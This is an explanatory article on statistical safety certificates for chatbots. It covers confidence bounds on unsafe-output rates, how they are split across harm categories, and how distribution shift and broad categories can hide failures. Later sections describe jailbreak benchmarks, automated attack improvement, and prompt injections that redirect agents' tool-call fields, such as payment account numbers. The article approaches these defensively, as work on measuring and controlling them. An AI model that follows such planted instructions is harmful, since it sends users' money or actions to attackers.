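# How the choice of harm categories shapes simultaneous safety guarantees

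## What a simultaneous safety certificate is and how it is computed

A simultaneous safety certificate is a set of upper limits on how often an AI system fails, one for each category of harm, together with a stated probability that all the limits hold at once. Testers can compute one from a single round of testing. They send a chatbot several thousand requests that it should refuse or handle with care, count the unsafe answers in categories such as violent crime, self-harm or privacy, and convert each count into a limit. The statistical methods are simple and mostly decades old. Choosing the categories is harder, because the same answers support different safety claims depending on how the categories are divided, how many there are, and whether they were chosen before the results came in.

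### From a count of failures to a limit

Leave the categories aside for a moment. A system's failure rate is the probability that it gives an unsafe output on a case drawn from a stated population, for example the pool of all prompts that a benchmark's writers produced. Nobody can read that probability off the system. Testers only have a sample, and they take it from a held-out test set, meaning cases that the developers did not use while building or tuning the system. (A developer who has seen the test prompts can repair the answers to those prompts and leave the failure rate on all the others where it was.)

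Suppose a system produces no unsafe output on 1,000 held-out prompts. Its failure rate could still be above zero. A system that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing such a test without a failure, so the result does little to rule that rate out. For a system that fails on one prompt in 100, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. An upper confidence bound is a rule for choosing a cutoff between those two rates, above which failure rates are treated as ruled out.

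The rule starts from a number δ (delta), the error budget, which is the probability of a false statement that the testers are willing to accept. With δ = 0.05 they get a 95% bound. If the failure rate is p, a single prompt passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability shrinks as p grows. The bound U is the rate at which it has shrunk to exactly δ:

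(1 − U)^n = δ, which gives U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

When U is small, this is very nearly ln(1/δ)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. At δ = 0.05 the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the shortcut 3/n is called the "rule of three". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the shortcut to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates the bound for existing test sets. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts and no harmful answers, the limit is 0.14%. Getting below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without a failure, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates for the false alarms of an AI-text detector.

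Now take a test of 12,000 prompts, again with no failures. The 95% bound is 0.025%, or about one prompt in 4,000.

The 95% describes the procedure: if many teams each ran a fresh test of the same fixed size, at least 95% of them would report a bound at or above the true failure rate. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system fails on fewer than 0.025% of prompts. That claim would require a prior opinion about how safe such systems tend to be, which the formula does not include. The bound is also not a forecast that the next 12,000 prompts will produce no failures.

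Many tests turn up failures, and the exact binomial bound handles them by the same reasoning. It is also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. Testers who saw k failures report the highest failure rate at which the probability of seeing k or fewer failures is still at least δ. For k = 0, this is the formula above. For larger k there is no equally simple formula, but any statistics package can compute the bound.

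*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the method is valid. A reported bound is false only if the true rate is above it. The testers choose the bound so that any higher rate would produce a count as low as the observed one with probability less than δ. So whatever the true rate is, the testers report a false bound with probability at most δ.

Published upper limits may not be directly comparable, because the bound can be one-sided or two-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines the two-sided version, which gives both a lower and an upper limit and assigns half the error budget to each. If 1,000 prompts produce no failures, the two-sided version gives an upper limit of 0.37%, while the one-sided version gives 0.30%. A safety certificate needs only the upper limit, so the one-sided version is the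 natural choice.

### Twelve bounds at once

Suppose the 12,000 prompts are sorted into 12 harm categories of 1,000 each, as in the official prompt set of *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for general-purpose chatbots from the nonprofit industry association MLCommons. The categories form a partition of the test set, so every prompt belongs to exactly one category.

If none of the 1,000 prompts in a category produces a harmful response, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful responses in that category is 0.30%. Testing twelve categories this way gives twelve bounds, each with 95% confidence, but does not give 95% confidence that all twelve hold at once.

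Suppose the true failure rate is 0.3% in every category, just above the limit that a category with no failures would get. In any one category, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 draws, and so of reporting a false limit, is 0.997^1000, or just under 5%. This is within the 5% error rate that the method allows for a single category. With separate draws in each of the twelve categories, the probability that all twelve limits are true is about 54%, and the probability that at least one is false is about 46%.

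The standard correction is the union bound, which many textbooks call Bonferroni. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never larger than the sum of their separate probabilities, because the sum counts overlaps more than once. The testers therefore set the limit for each of K categories so that it fails with probability at most δ/K. These probabilities sum to at most δ, so all K limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, which makes them a simultaneous certificate.

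With K = 12 and δ = 0.05, each category gets a budget of about 0.0042. The zero-failure bound for 1,000 prompts becomes 1 − 0.0042^(1/1000), or about 0.55%. In the unlucky case, now with a true rate of 0.55% in every category, again just above the limit, the chance that at least one of the twelve limits is false is 4.7%.

| Failures among 1,000 prompts in a category | Observed failure rate | 95% bound for that category alone | Bound in a joint 95% certificate for 12 categories |
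|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 0.55% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% | 0.76% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The same test of 12,000 prompts with no failures therefore supports either one overall limit of 0.025% or twelve joint limits of 0.55%, about 22 times as high. Most of that gap arises because each category has only a twelfth of the prompts, which multiplies the limit by twelve. Splitting the error budget among the categories multiplies it by another 1.8. The overall limit applies to a mixture in which every category supplies exactly a twelfth of the cases, and it leaves open how the failures are spread among them. It remains valid if testers draw exactly 1,000 prompts per category instead of 12,000 from one pool. For a given average failure rate, unequal rates across categories make a test with no failures less likely, so the formula errs on the safe side. If testers want to publish the overall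 limit and the twelve category limits with joint 95% confidence, they have to split the error budget thirteen ways. This barely changes the category limits but raises the overall limit from 0.025% to 0.046%.

The union bound holds even when the separate bounds are not independent, so testers can use it even if a weakness in one harm category tends to go with a weakness in another. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, relies on this when it splits a 5% budget 315 ways among overlapping tests that share the same images. An equal split is the simplest option, but more efficient methods exist, and testers may prefer an unequal split when some harms are worse than others.

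*RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure outside chatbot safety, to language models that grade student essays. The system proposes an edit to the grading instructions and accepts it only if the edit corrects enough old errors without introducing too many new ones at any score boundary on a list, which the experimenters fix before they look at any outcomes. Each requirement gets its own exact one-sided bound, and the requirements share the error budget equally. If a sample is too small to meet its limit even with a perfect result, the experimenters record the edit as unsupported rather than failed.

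AILuminate does not issue a certificate. It grades systems on the observed percentage of unsafe answers, and its top grade, "Excellent", requires 0.1% or less, both overall and within a single hazard. One unsafe answer in 1,000 meets that threshold, but the table shows that the corresponding guarantee is only 0.47% for that hazard alone, and 0.76% as one of twelve limits that must hold together. With 1,000 prompts per hazard, even a perfect score cannot establish a failure rate of 0.1% or less.

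### How long the lists are

A list of this kind is called a harm taxonomy. People use it to sort harmful requests, outputs or outcomes into categories, sometimes at several levels. There is no agreed taxonomy. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) counts more than 1,600 risks in 65 published frameworks. The repository's maintainers group these risks into 7 domains and 24 subdomains.

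AILuminate's list has only 12 hazards because Ghosh and colleagues wanted a common standard that companies and regulators in different countries would adopt, and they judged that it had to be simple. Five hazards are physical (violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons), five are nonphysical (nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy), and two depend on context (sexual content and specialized advice). A company may switch off the last two where they do not apply. The list has changed once since the draft of April 2024, which had 13 categories and tests for seven of them, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024). In June 2026, MLCommons still gave the number as 12, and its newer benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards,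 uses the same taxonomy.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, examined ten earlier sets of unsafe requests and found the categories too coarse and the coverage uneven, with self-harm less than a third as common as fraud. They built a taxonomy of 44 classes in 4 domains by merging the ten older lists and splitting vague headings such as "illegal activities". GPT-4 sorted the old prompts into the new classes, and the four reviewing authors checked the prompts that did not fit by hand until they agreed that no further changes were needed. Each class has 10 prompts. The benchmark is meant to measure which requests a model refuses and to let users ignore the classes they consider harmless.

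The longest of the three lists is the taxonomy in *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It is extracted from 8 government regulations and 16 corporate policies, so that test results can be related to what regulators and companies have prohibited. The taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories, and the benchmark tests models with 5,694 prompts spread over the lowest level.

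| Taxonomy | Purpose | Categories | Prompts per category | 95% bound for one clean category, taken alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Common industry standard for chatbots | 12 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| SORRY-Bench | Balanced measurement of refusals | 44 | 10 | 26% |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Match with regulations and company policies | 314 | about 18 | about 15% |

The last column shows the zero-failure formula applied to each test set, before any split of the error budget. SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench serve their intended purpose of comparing models and finding weak spots, but at their finest level they have far too few prompts per category to support a certificate. A model could refuse all ten prompts in a SORRY-Bench class and still comply with a quarter of such requests.

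### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Every figure so far depends on three conditions, and a certificate that violates one of them can be badly wrong yet look the same as a valid one.

First, the test cases must be independent draws from the population that the certificate covers. Prompt writers usually produce a template and then vary it, and a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely too. AILuminate's suppliers were allowed to write some prompts as variants of a seed prompt. Kaur estimates the resulting loss of information with a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the nominal sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of variants and ρ is the correlation within a family. Families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 give a divisor of 3.4. A category of 1,000 such prompts therefore carries about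 as much information as 294 independent ones, and its limit in the twelve-category certificate rises from 0.55% to roughly 1.8%. Kaur treats this substitution only as a rough guide and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly. The union bound does not solve the problem, because it allows for dependence between the categories' bounds but does not correct a bound computed from correlated prompts.

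A certificate must also state which population of prompts it covers. AILuminate's official prompts are a random sample from a larger pool that three suppliers wrote on commission, so a bound computed from them strictly applies only to that pool. No number of safe answers to these prompts can establish whether the bound also holds for what real users type.

The whole system has to stay fixed as well, including the model weights, hidden instructions, safety filters and sampling settings. Nazeri and colleagues ran one model on one prompt at two values of the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. They saw no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0. An operator who changes the temperature after the test has a different system, which the certificate doesn't cover. The size of the test must be fixed too. Testers who keep adding prompts until the bound looks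 good enough need a different calculation, because the ordinary one assumes that the results didn't influence when the test ended.

The third condition is a fixed scoring rule for deciding which outputs count as unsafe. A stricter judge will find a higher failure rate in the same system, as Kaur points out, and the bound applies to the outputs that the judge flags. In large tests the judge is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues regard evaluator error as the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate's scores. If a judge catches only 80% of unsafe answers in every category, a limit of 0.55% on flagged answers implies a limit of about 0.68% on unsafe ones.

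The rule must also specify what counts as one case. In Kaur's example from the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model, evaluators drew five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had at least one response worse than a reference refusal. The two-sided 95% interval for the rate per prompt runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated because the card does not give how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than the refusal.

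## What the choice of categories makes the certificate promise

Users send unequal numbers of requests about weapons, privacy and self-harm, and the proportions differ between products. If testers have a limit for each category, they can calculate an overall limit for any proportions without running another test. The changes in use they can handle this way depend on where they set the boundaries between categories.

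### Any mix of the same categories

Let p_k be the true failure rate in category k, and u_k the limit that the certificate gives for it. The share w_k is the fraction of all cases in real use that belong to category k. The shares add up to 1, and together they form the deployment mix. A randomly drawn case comes from category k with probability w_k and then fails with probability p_k, so the overall failure rate is a weighted average:

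overall failure rate = w_1·p_1 + w_2·p_2 + … + w_K·p_K.

If all the limits are true, replacing each p_k with u_k can only raise the sum. A weighted average also never exceeds the largest number in it. Hence

overall failure rate ≤ w_1·u_1 + w_2·u_2 + … + w_K·u_K ≤ the largest u_k.

An operator needs to know the mix to use the first inequality, but not the second. Both follow by arithmetic whenever the K limits hold, so neither uses any more of the error budget. The 95% confidence therefore applies to every mix simultaneously, including mixes nobody considered during the test.

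Suppose a chatbot gives five unsafe answers in the self-harm category and none in the other eleven. Its joint limits are 1.4% for self-harm and 0.55% for each of the others. If requests of the tested kind are spread equally across the twelve categories, the overall limit is 0.62%. If a company builds the chatbot into a counselling app where 60% of such requests concern self-harm, the limit rises to 0.6 × 1.4% + 0.4 × 0.55%, or about 1.1%. It would reach its maximum of 1.4% if every such request concerned self-harm.

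Pooling the test results would give a single limit of 0.09%, which looks much better but holds only for the equal mix. A chatbot that fails on 1% of self-harm requests and on nothing else meets this limit, but it would fail on 0.6% of requests in the counselling app.

Engineers of nuclear protection systems have the same problem. Their software must shut a reactor down after any of several kinds of event, and the standard calculation assumes that the test contains each kind in the proportion in which it occurs in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what happens when the proportions differ. If a system passes every test, and class k received n_k of the tests, the overall failure rate is at most about

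(the largest value of w_k / n_k) × ln(1/δ).

The class with the most real use per test determines the bound. In one example, five classes of event receive 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500 tests. All 3,000 tests succeed, which gives a 95% confidence bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, provided the classes are as common in real use as in the tests. The class with six tests makes up 0.2% of the total. If its share in operation grows to 10.2%, the bound rises to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that class limits the worst case to 2.3 times the original bound. With 300 extra tests of every class, the original bound holds even if shares shift by up to ten percentage points.

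For twelve categories of 1,000 prompts and no failures, this formula gives 0.025% for an equal mix and 0.30% for the worst possible mix. The second figure is lower than the joint certificate's 0.55% because Bishop and Povyakalo's bound applies only when the whole test has no failures. A system with a failure rate above 0.30% in any category has less than a 5% chance of passing all 12,000 prompts, so testers who decide beforehand to publish only after a perfect result can state a limit of 0.30% for all twelve categories together. If there is even one unsafe answer, they can't publish a limit. The union bound's limits are higher, but testers can use it with any number of failures in each category.

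### When the change happens inside a category

The derivation assumes that p_k is the same in the test and in real use. Each category's share of cases can change freely, but the cases within each category must come from the same distribution as in the test.

Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, write this assumption down as a model with two steps. The first step draws a group, with probabilities that may differ between the test and real use. The second draws a case from within that group, in the same way both times. Their illustration is a study of a city's pupils in which some schools take part more readily than others. As long as the researchers pick pupils at random within each school, they can correct for the uneven participation. (If the keenest pupils in each school volunteered, no reweighting of schools would help.)

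The self-harm category has a limit of 1.4%. Suppose 95% of its test prompts ask for something harmful directly, and the chatbot fails on 0.1% of them. The other 5% wrap the request in a short story, and the chatbot fails on 8% of those. The category's failure rate is then just under 0.5%, so the testers should expect about five failures in 1,000 prompts.

A few months later, half of all self-harm requests use the story trick. The failure rate in the category is now about 4%, nearly three times the limit, even if self-harm requests are no more common than before. In the counselling app, self-harm requests alone raise the overall failure rate to 2.4%, although it was supposed to stay at or below 1.4% for every mix.

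If the testers had put direct requests and stories in separate categories, the same change would have been a shift between categories, and the certificate would have covered it. The limit for stories would have been high, because it would have rested on only 50 prompts, several of which produced failures. But an operator reading the certificate would have seen that limit.

Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) prove a general version of this in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*. Like Bhattacharyya and Barber, they study conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers and controls how often the correct one is missing from it. A missing answer counts as a failure here. Their condition concerns the ratio of each type of case's frequency in real use to its frequency in the test. The guarantee carries over to real use if this ratio is a weighted sum of the functions that mark membership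 in the chosen groups. If the categories do not overlap, the ratio must be constant within each one, so if one kind of self-harm request becomes twice as common, every other kind must too. The theorem's margin of error is proportional to the largest ratio, so it is ten times as wide if some type of case may become ten times as common. The theorem also allows overlapping groups, which extend it to more kinds of change.

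### From fine categories to broad ones

One taxonomy refines another if it results from splitting the other's categories. Limits for the finer categories also give limits for the coarser ones. If a broad category S joins several fine ones, its failure rate is the sum of w_k·p_k over those fine categories, divided by the sum of their shares w_k. This is again a weighted average of the p_k, so it is at most the largest u_k in S. These limits hold for every S at once because they follow from the fine limits, which already hold together.

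Twelve limits therefore give a limit for each of the 4,095 combinations of categories, with the same joint 95% confidence. These combinations include AILuminate's group of five physical hazards and the eleven hazards that remain when a company switches off the test for sexual content.

These extra limits need no more data or error budget, but they are not the lowest available. With no failures on their 5,000 combined prompts, the five physical hazards support a 95% limit of 0.06% if the testers compute no other limits. The limit inherited from the fine categories is 0.55%. However, the 0.06% limit applies only when the five hazards are equally common, while the 0.55% limit holds for any proportions among them.

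A low failure rate for a broad category does not guarantee a low rate in each of its parts. If the category has two equally common halves, an overall rate of 0.5% could mean 0.5% in each half, or zero in one and 1% in the other. A smaller hidden part could have a far higher rate. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an extreme example in which a system reaches its 90% target by covering every familiar case and missing the unfamiliar ones.

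### Sorting by harm, by user or by attack

The arithmetic doesn't require the categories to be types of harm. Testers could sort the same prompts by who sends them or by the trick they use, and each way of sorting produces a different certificate.

The table shows a hypothetical chatbot whose operator accepts a failure rate of at most 1% (the tolerance) in any category. The three topics are equally common, and children send a tenth of the requests on each.

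| Topic | Failure rate, adults (90% of requests) | Failure rate, children (10% of requests) | Failure rate, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 5.0% | 0.68% |
| Privacy | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0.58% |
| Specialized advice | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.78% |
| All topics | 0.2% | 5.0% | 0.68% |

Every topic meets the tolerance, but the rate for children as a group is five times the tolerance. These are true rates, not estimates, so a larger test by topic would only confirm that every topic meets the tolerance.

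Limits by topic and limits by user group also hold under different changes in use. If the children's share grows from 10% to 30%, all three topics exceed the 1% tolerance, with self-harm at 1.6%. Limits by user group would still hold after that change, but not after a change in what children ask about. For example, if children came to ask only for specialized advice, their failure rate would rise from 5% to 6%.

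Evidence suggests that differences between users are large in practice. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put ordinary questions about health and money to the chatbots GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model rated the safety of the answers on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for users whose circumstances it was given. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user, but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, who might combine low income, chronic illness and isolation. In a second experiment, the researchers added personal details to the prompts so that the chatbots could adapt their answers, but this did not fully close the gap. They did not formally validate the model's ratings against those of human raters, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy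 than its size.

A certificate by user group is harder to produce than it looks from the table. The verdict on an answer may depend on who receives it, so testers cannot always take the verdicts from a test by topic and regroup them by user.

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested language models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Scores for child-appropriate safety were 8.6% to 46.8% higher when the wording suggested a child than when it gave no clue, and stating the age added another 9.9% to 30.4%. "Children" is therefore a broad category, and a limit that testers obtained from prompts with a stated age would not apply to a service whose young users seldom mention their age.

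Sorting by attack method separates prompts that differ even more. In its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons tests the same systems with and without publicly known attacks, using identical evaluators, and reports the difference for each hazard and overall. According to MLCommons, none of the 39 models tested scored as well under attack as in the ordinary safety test. A hazard limit based on plain prompts is therefore likely to fail once jailbreaks make up more of the traffic.

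The contents of attack categories are also the most likely to change, because attackers search for whatever works. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval automatically improved its attack prompts, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. If the weak and strong versions belong to the same category, the limit for that category no longer holds after the improvement. The study also found that techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against another, so a list of the most dangerous methods for one chatbot may be a poor guide to those for another.

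AILuminate's prompts are each labeled with one of two types of user: naive users, who ask straightforwardly, and knowledgeable users, who try simple tricks such as claiming to be safety researchers. The benchmark grades only by hazard, but Ghosh and colleagues list grading by type of user or jailbreak as a possible improvement. With 12,000 clean prompts spread evenly across hazards and types of user, testers could issue fourteen joint limits, 0.56% for each of the twelve hazards and 0.09% for each of the two types of user. These limits cover a change in the mix of hazards or in the mix of users, but generally not both at once. If knowledgeable users mainly send weapons prompts, testers need a limit for each combination of hazard and type of user.

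There are 24 such combinations with about 500 prompts each, and their joint limits are 1.2%. Because limits on fine categories carry over to unions, these 24 also yield limits for every hazard and both types of user. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, describe this crossing of lists as the baseline solution for overlapping groups, but note that the guarantee for a group gets weaker when the crossing breaks it into many small pieces.

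### All requests or only hostile ones

Even after the testers have settled on a topic, "the failure rate for privacy" can mean two things. It can be the proportion of all privacy-related requests that lead to an unsafe answer, or the proportion of hostile requests, meaning those that someone wrote to obtain an unsafe answer. If h is the share of hostile requests in the category, a the failure rate on them and b the failure rate on all the others, then

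failure rate over all requests = h·a + (1 − h)·b.

AILuminate's scores are essentially of the second kind, since its suppliers wrote the prompts to elicit harmful answers. Suppose such a test gives a limit of 0.55%, and 2% of real privacy requests are hostile. If ordinary requests never lead to unsafe answers, the limit over all privacy requests is 0.011%, or about one in 9,000. If the 0.55% limit instead applied to all privacy requests, the chatbot could fail on up to 27.5% of the hostile ones.

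The questions in Kempermann and colleagues' study were ordinary requests for advice, and some users got answers that the judge considered unsafe for them, so b should not be assumed to be zero. With b at only 0.1%, the total in the example rises from 0.011% to 0.109%, and ordinary requests cause nine-tenths of the failures. A test made up of hostile prompts gives no upper limit on the failures from ordinary requests.

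The share of hostile requests can also change quickly. If an organised campaign raises it from 2% to 20%, the failure rate over all requests may rise almost tenfold, while a limit on the failure rate among hostile requests still holds as long as the attacks are of the same kind as before. If testers treat hostile and ordinary requests as two subcategories and publish a limit for each, an operator can calculate a limit on the overall rate for any hostile share h.

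The choice of denominator also affects comparisons. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many claims about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that are not comparable. Two certificates could both limit privacy failures to 0.55%, one as a share of hostile requests and the other as a share of all requests. If 2% of requests are hostile and the rest cause no failures, the second allows 50 times as many failures as the first.

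### When the mix is unknown

Before launch, an operator rarely knows what share of requests will be hostile or fall into any other category. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, address this problem for models trained on data from many people's phones. In one of their examples, most of the data comes from expensive phones, and 70% of those phones' owners are technical users, but 95% of the people the model has to serve are not. They judge a model by its worst average loss over a set of permitted mixes, which avoids having to guess the right mix. They also prove that, even with unlimited data, a model trained for equal shares can do worse on this measure than the best available model.

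If every mix of requests is permitted, the worst mix consists entirely of the worst group, so the overall bound is the largest u_k in the certificate. Restricting the permitted mixes can lower that bound. For the chatbot with a limit of 1.4% for self-harm and 0.55% for each of the other eleven categories, an operator who can ensure that self-harm never exceeds 20% of requests can claim an overall limit of about 0.72%.

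An experiment in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) shows the practical drawback of calibrating for the worst case. The researchers took an image classifier and 26 groups of image classes, simulated 100 deployment mixes, and aimed for prediction sets that contain the correct label 95% of the time. The standard method, calibrated on an even mix, fell short for some of the mixes. A method calibrated for the hardest group reached 95% on all of them but overshot by a wide margin, so its prediction sets were larger than necessary.

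Their own method trains a second classifier to recognise which group an image belongs to, and weights the calibration data accordingly. It stayed close to 95% across the mixes. The proof for one version requires only the classifier's estimates of the group shares to be correct on average in each mix, which is much easier than identifying every image's group correctly.

Bhattacharyya and Barber calculate how much estimating the shares weakens the coverage guarantee. If the shares are known, the guaranteed coverage falls short of its target by at most the largest value of w_k/n_k, which is no more than 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases per category, whatever the mix. If the operator has to estimate the shares from m new cases, this limit grows by 1/(m + 1), so 999 cases add another 0.1 points. Someone has to sort these cases into categories but does not have to judge the system's answers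 to them. The guarantee is weaker than a certificate because it holds only on average over the calibration sets that the researchers might have drawn, and only for the mix in question.

Wang and colleagues also tried a version that needs no category labels and gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. They used it to detect false answers by the language model Llama 3 8B on varying mixtures of trivia questions and mathematics problems. The proportion of false answers it caught varied less from mix to mix than with the standard method, but they give no proof for it. All their simulations changed only the proportions of the groups, so the results do not extend to changes within a group, such as the spread of the story trick.

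## How a broad category can hide a dangerous subcategory

A category's limit applies only to the average over its cases. If a privacy category is mostly harmless questions about data protection, it can stay within its limit even if the few attempts to find a stranger's home address often succeed.

### How often a small group can fail

Suppose a group makes up a share p of a category. Let r be the failure rate in the group and s the failure rate in the rest of the category. Then

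category failure rate = p·r + (1 − p)·s.

The second term can't be negative, so p·r is at most the failure rate of the whole category. If that rate is at most ε (epsilon), it follows that

r ≤ ε/p.

This is the dilution bound. It is tight, meaning that no smaller upper limit on r follows from the same information. If the rest of the category never fails, s is zero and r can equal ε/p.

A limit of 0.5% on a category's failure rate allows 50 failures in 10,000 requests. A group that makes up 2% of the category accounts for 200 of those requests. If all 50 failures fall in the group, its failure rate is 25%, the highest the limit allows. For a group that makes up 10% of the category, the maximum is 5%. If a group makes up 0.5% or less of the category, the system could fail on every request in the group and the category would still meet its limit.

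Small groups can't all be this bad at once, because they share the same 50 failures. In a category with a failure limit of ε, the groups with a failure rate of t or more make up at most ε/t of the cases, by Markov's inequality. With a limit of 0.5%, groups that fail at least 5% of the time make up at most a tenth of the cases.

The average is enough for an operator who cares only about the total number of failures. It becomes misleading if failures in the small group do more harm than other failures, or if the group grows, as the story requests did in the self-harm example.

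### The fields of a tool call

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies dilution in AI agents, which are language models that act through tool calls. A tool call names an operation, such as sending an email, and fills in fields such as the recipient and the body. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. An injection that changes the account number on a payment can send the money to a thief, while one that changes the wording of an email may do little damage.

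The researchers assign each field of an action a role. A "target" field determines where the action goes, a "credential" field which authority it uses, and a "content" field what it contains. A detector scores each field by how much more it resembles the untrusted text than it resembles the user's request. A controller lets the field through if its score is at or below a threshold, which the researchers choose using recorded cases with known outcomes. They count a violation when planted text has changed a field against the user's intent and the controller lets that field through.

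The paper's "concentration gap" is the dilution bound applied to roles. About 12% of the fields in its tests were targets, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields permits a violation rate of about 8% among targets if every violation falls on a target.

The paper also proves that a controller calibrated only on averages cannot avoid this problem. The proof compares two imaginary worlds. Suppose every tool call in both worlds has 50 fields, one of which is a target. Some calls contain exactly one corrupted field, and the detector's scores do not distinguish these calls from clean ones. The corrupted field is always the target in the first world and always ordinary content in the second.

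The calibration data contain only the scores and the fraction of fields in each call that went wrong. That fraction is one in 50 for a corrupted call in either world, so the controller's rule is the same in both. If the rule's overall violation rate is 0.5%, the rate among targets is 25% in the first world and zero in the second. More calibration data would not help, because the data look the same in both worlds.

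The controller can still guarantee a limit α for targets, but only by keeping the overall rate below α·p. With a 1% limit and a 12% share, the overall rate must stay below 0.12%. The controller therefore has to block more fields, including harmless ones, even in the world where nobody ever attacks a target. Rahman and colleagues call this loss of usefulness the "price of coarseness". Their two worlds are a worst case, since a real detector gives at least some indication of which fields are corrupted. Experiments are needed to measure the loss in practice.

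Their alternative is a separate threshold for each role. They choose the highest threshold at which

(violations let through + 1) / (calibration fields with that role + 1)

stays within the role's limit. This controls the violation rate on average over the calibration samples they might have drawn. For a simultaneous certificate, they use the exact binomial bound instead and split the error budget equally.

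Using the same data to choose a threshold and certify it is valid here, though often a mistake elsewhere, because raising the threshold can only let more violations through. An unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the violation rate in the sample is below the true rate at the point where thresholds become unsafe. That point does not depend on the sample, so the usual bound applies there.

### What separate limits achieved and what they cost

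Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, office, messaging and travel tasks with prompt injections. With a single 10% limit for all fields, the violation rate among targets was 10.5% for GPT-4o, 8.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, and between 0% and 5.4% for the other four. With a separate 1% limit for targets, there were no violations among targets for any model, although the test sets were small enough that the true rate could be as high as 2.1%.

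On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the average was even more misleading. With GPT-4o-mini and a single 10% limit, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, yet the controller let through every attacked target field. With separate limits, the violation rate among targets was zero.

Part of this difference comes from comparing a 10% limit with a 1% limit. For a fairer comparison, the researchers calibrated four kinds of single threshold to the same 1% limit for targets, including versions that gave extra weight to risky or rare fields. All four exceeded the limit on at least one model, and the worst reached 21.2%, while separate thresholds stayed at or below 0.3%.

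The table shows averages over the six models in the main comparison. The controller can reject a suspicious call or replace the suspicious value with a trusted one. The fixed threshold imitates PACT, a defense that tracks where each argument came from.

| Control | Attacks that reached a high-risk field | Tasks completed, rejecting suspicious calls | Tasks completed, restoring trusted values |
|---|---|---|---|
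| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| Single limit for all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixed threshold modeled on PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Separate limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

Separate limits stopped every attack, but with rejection the agents completed fewer than a third as many tasks as they did without a defense. An operator who can tolerate 2% of attacks succeeding would get much more work done with the fixed threshold. These completion rates are estimates, because a replay cannot show how an agent would have changed its plan after the controller blocked a call.

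The single fixed threshold was less reliable when conditions changed. Across eight tests with new attacks or different models, it kept violations among targets within a 2% limit in 61% of cases on average, while separate thresholds did so every time. A further experiment suggests that the division into roles was the main reason. Without recalibration, separate thresholds met the limit in all eight conditions, whether the researchers set them by the statistical method or simply fixed them, while a single threshold set by the statistical method met it in 57.5% of cases. The certificate does not cover these new conditions, so the results show only what happened in the tests.

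The method also depends on correct role labels. The violation rate among targets rose to 1.9% when the researchers mislabeled 10% of the fields, and to 4.5% when they mislabeled 30%.

The limit for targets covers attacked and untouched fields together, so it depends on how common attacks are, just as a limit over all requests depends on the share of hostile ones. In the AgentDojo data, between 85% and 94% of target fields were attacked, so the rate among attacked fields was close to the overall rate. For settings with fewer attacks, Rahman and colleagues describe a version calibrated only on attacked fields.

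### A role too rare to certify alone

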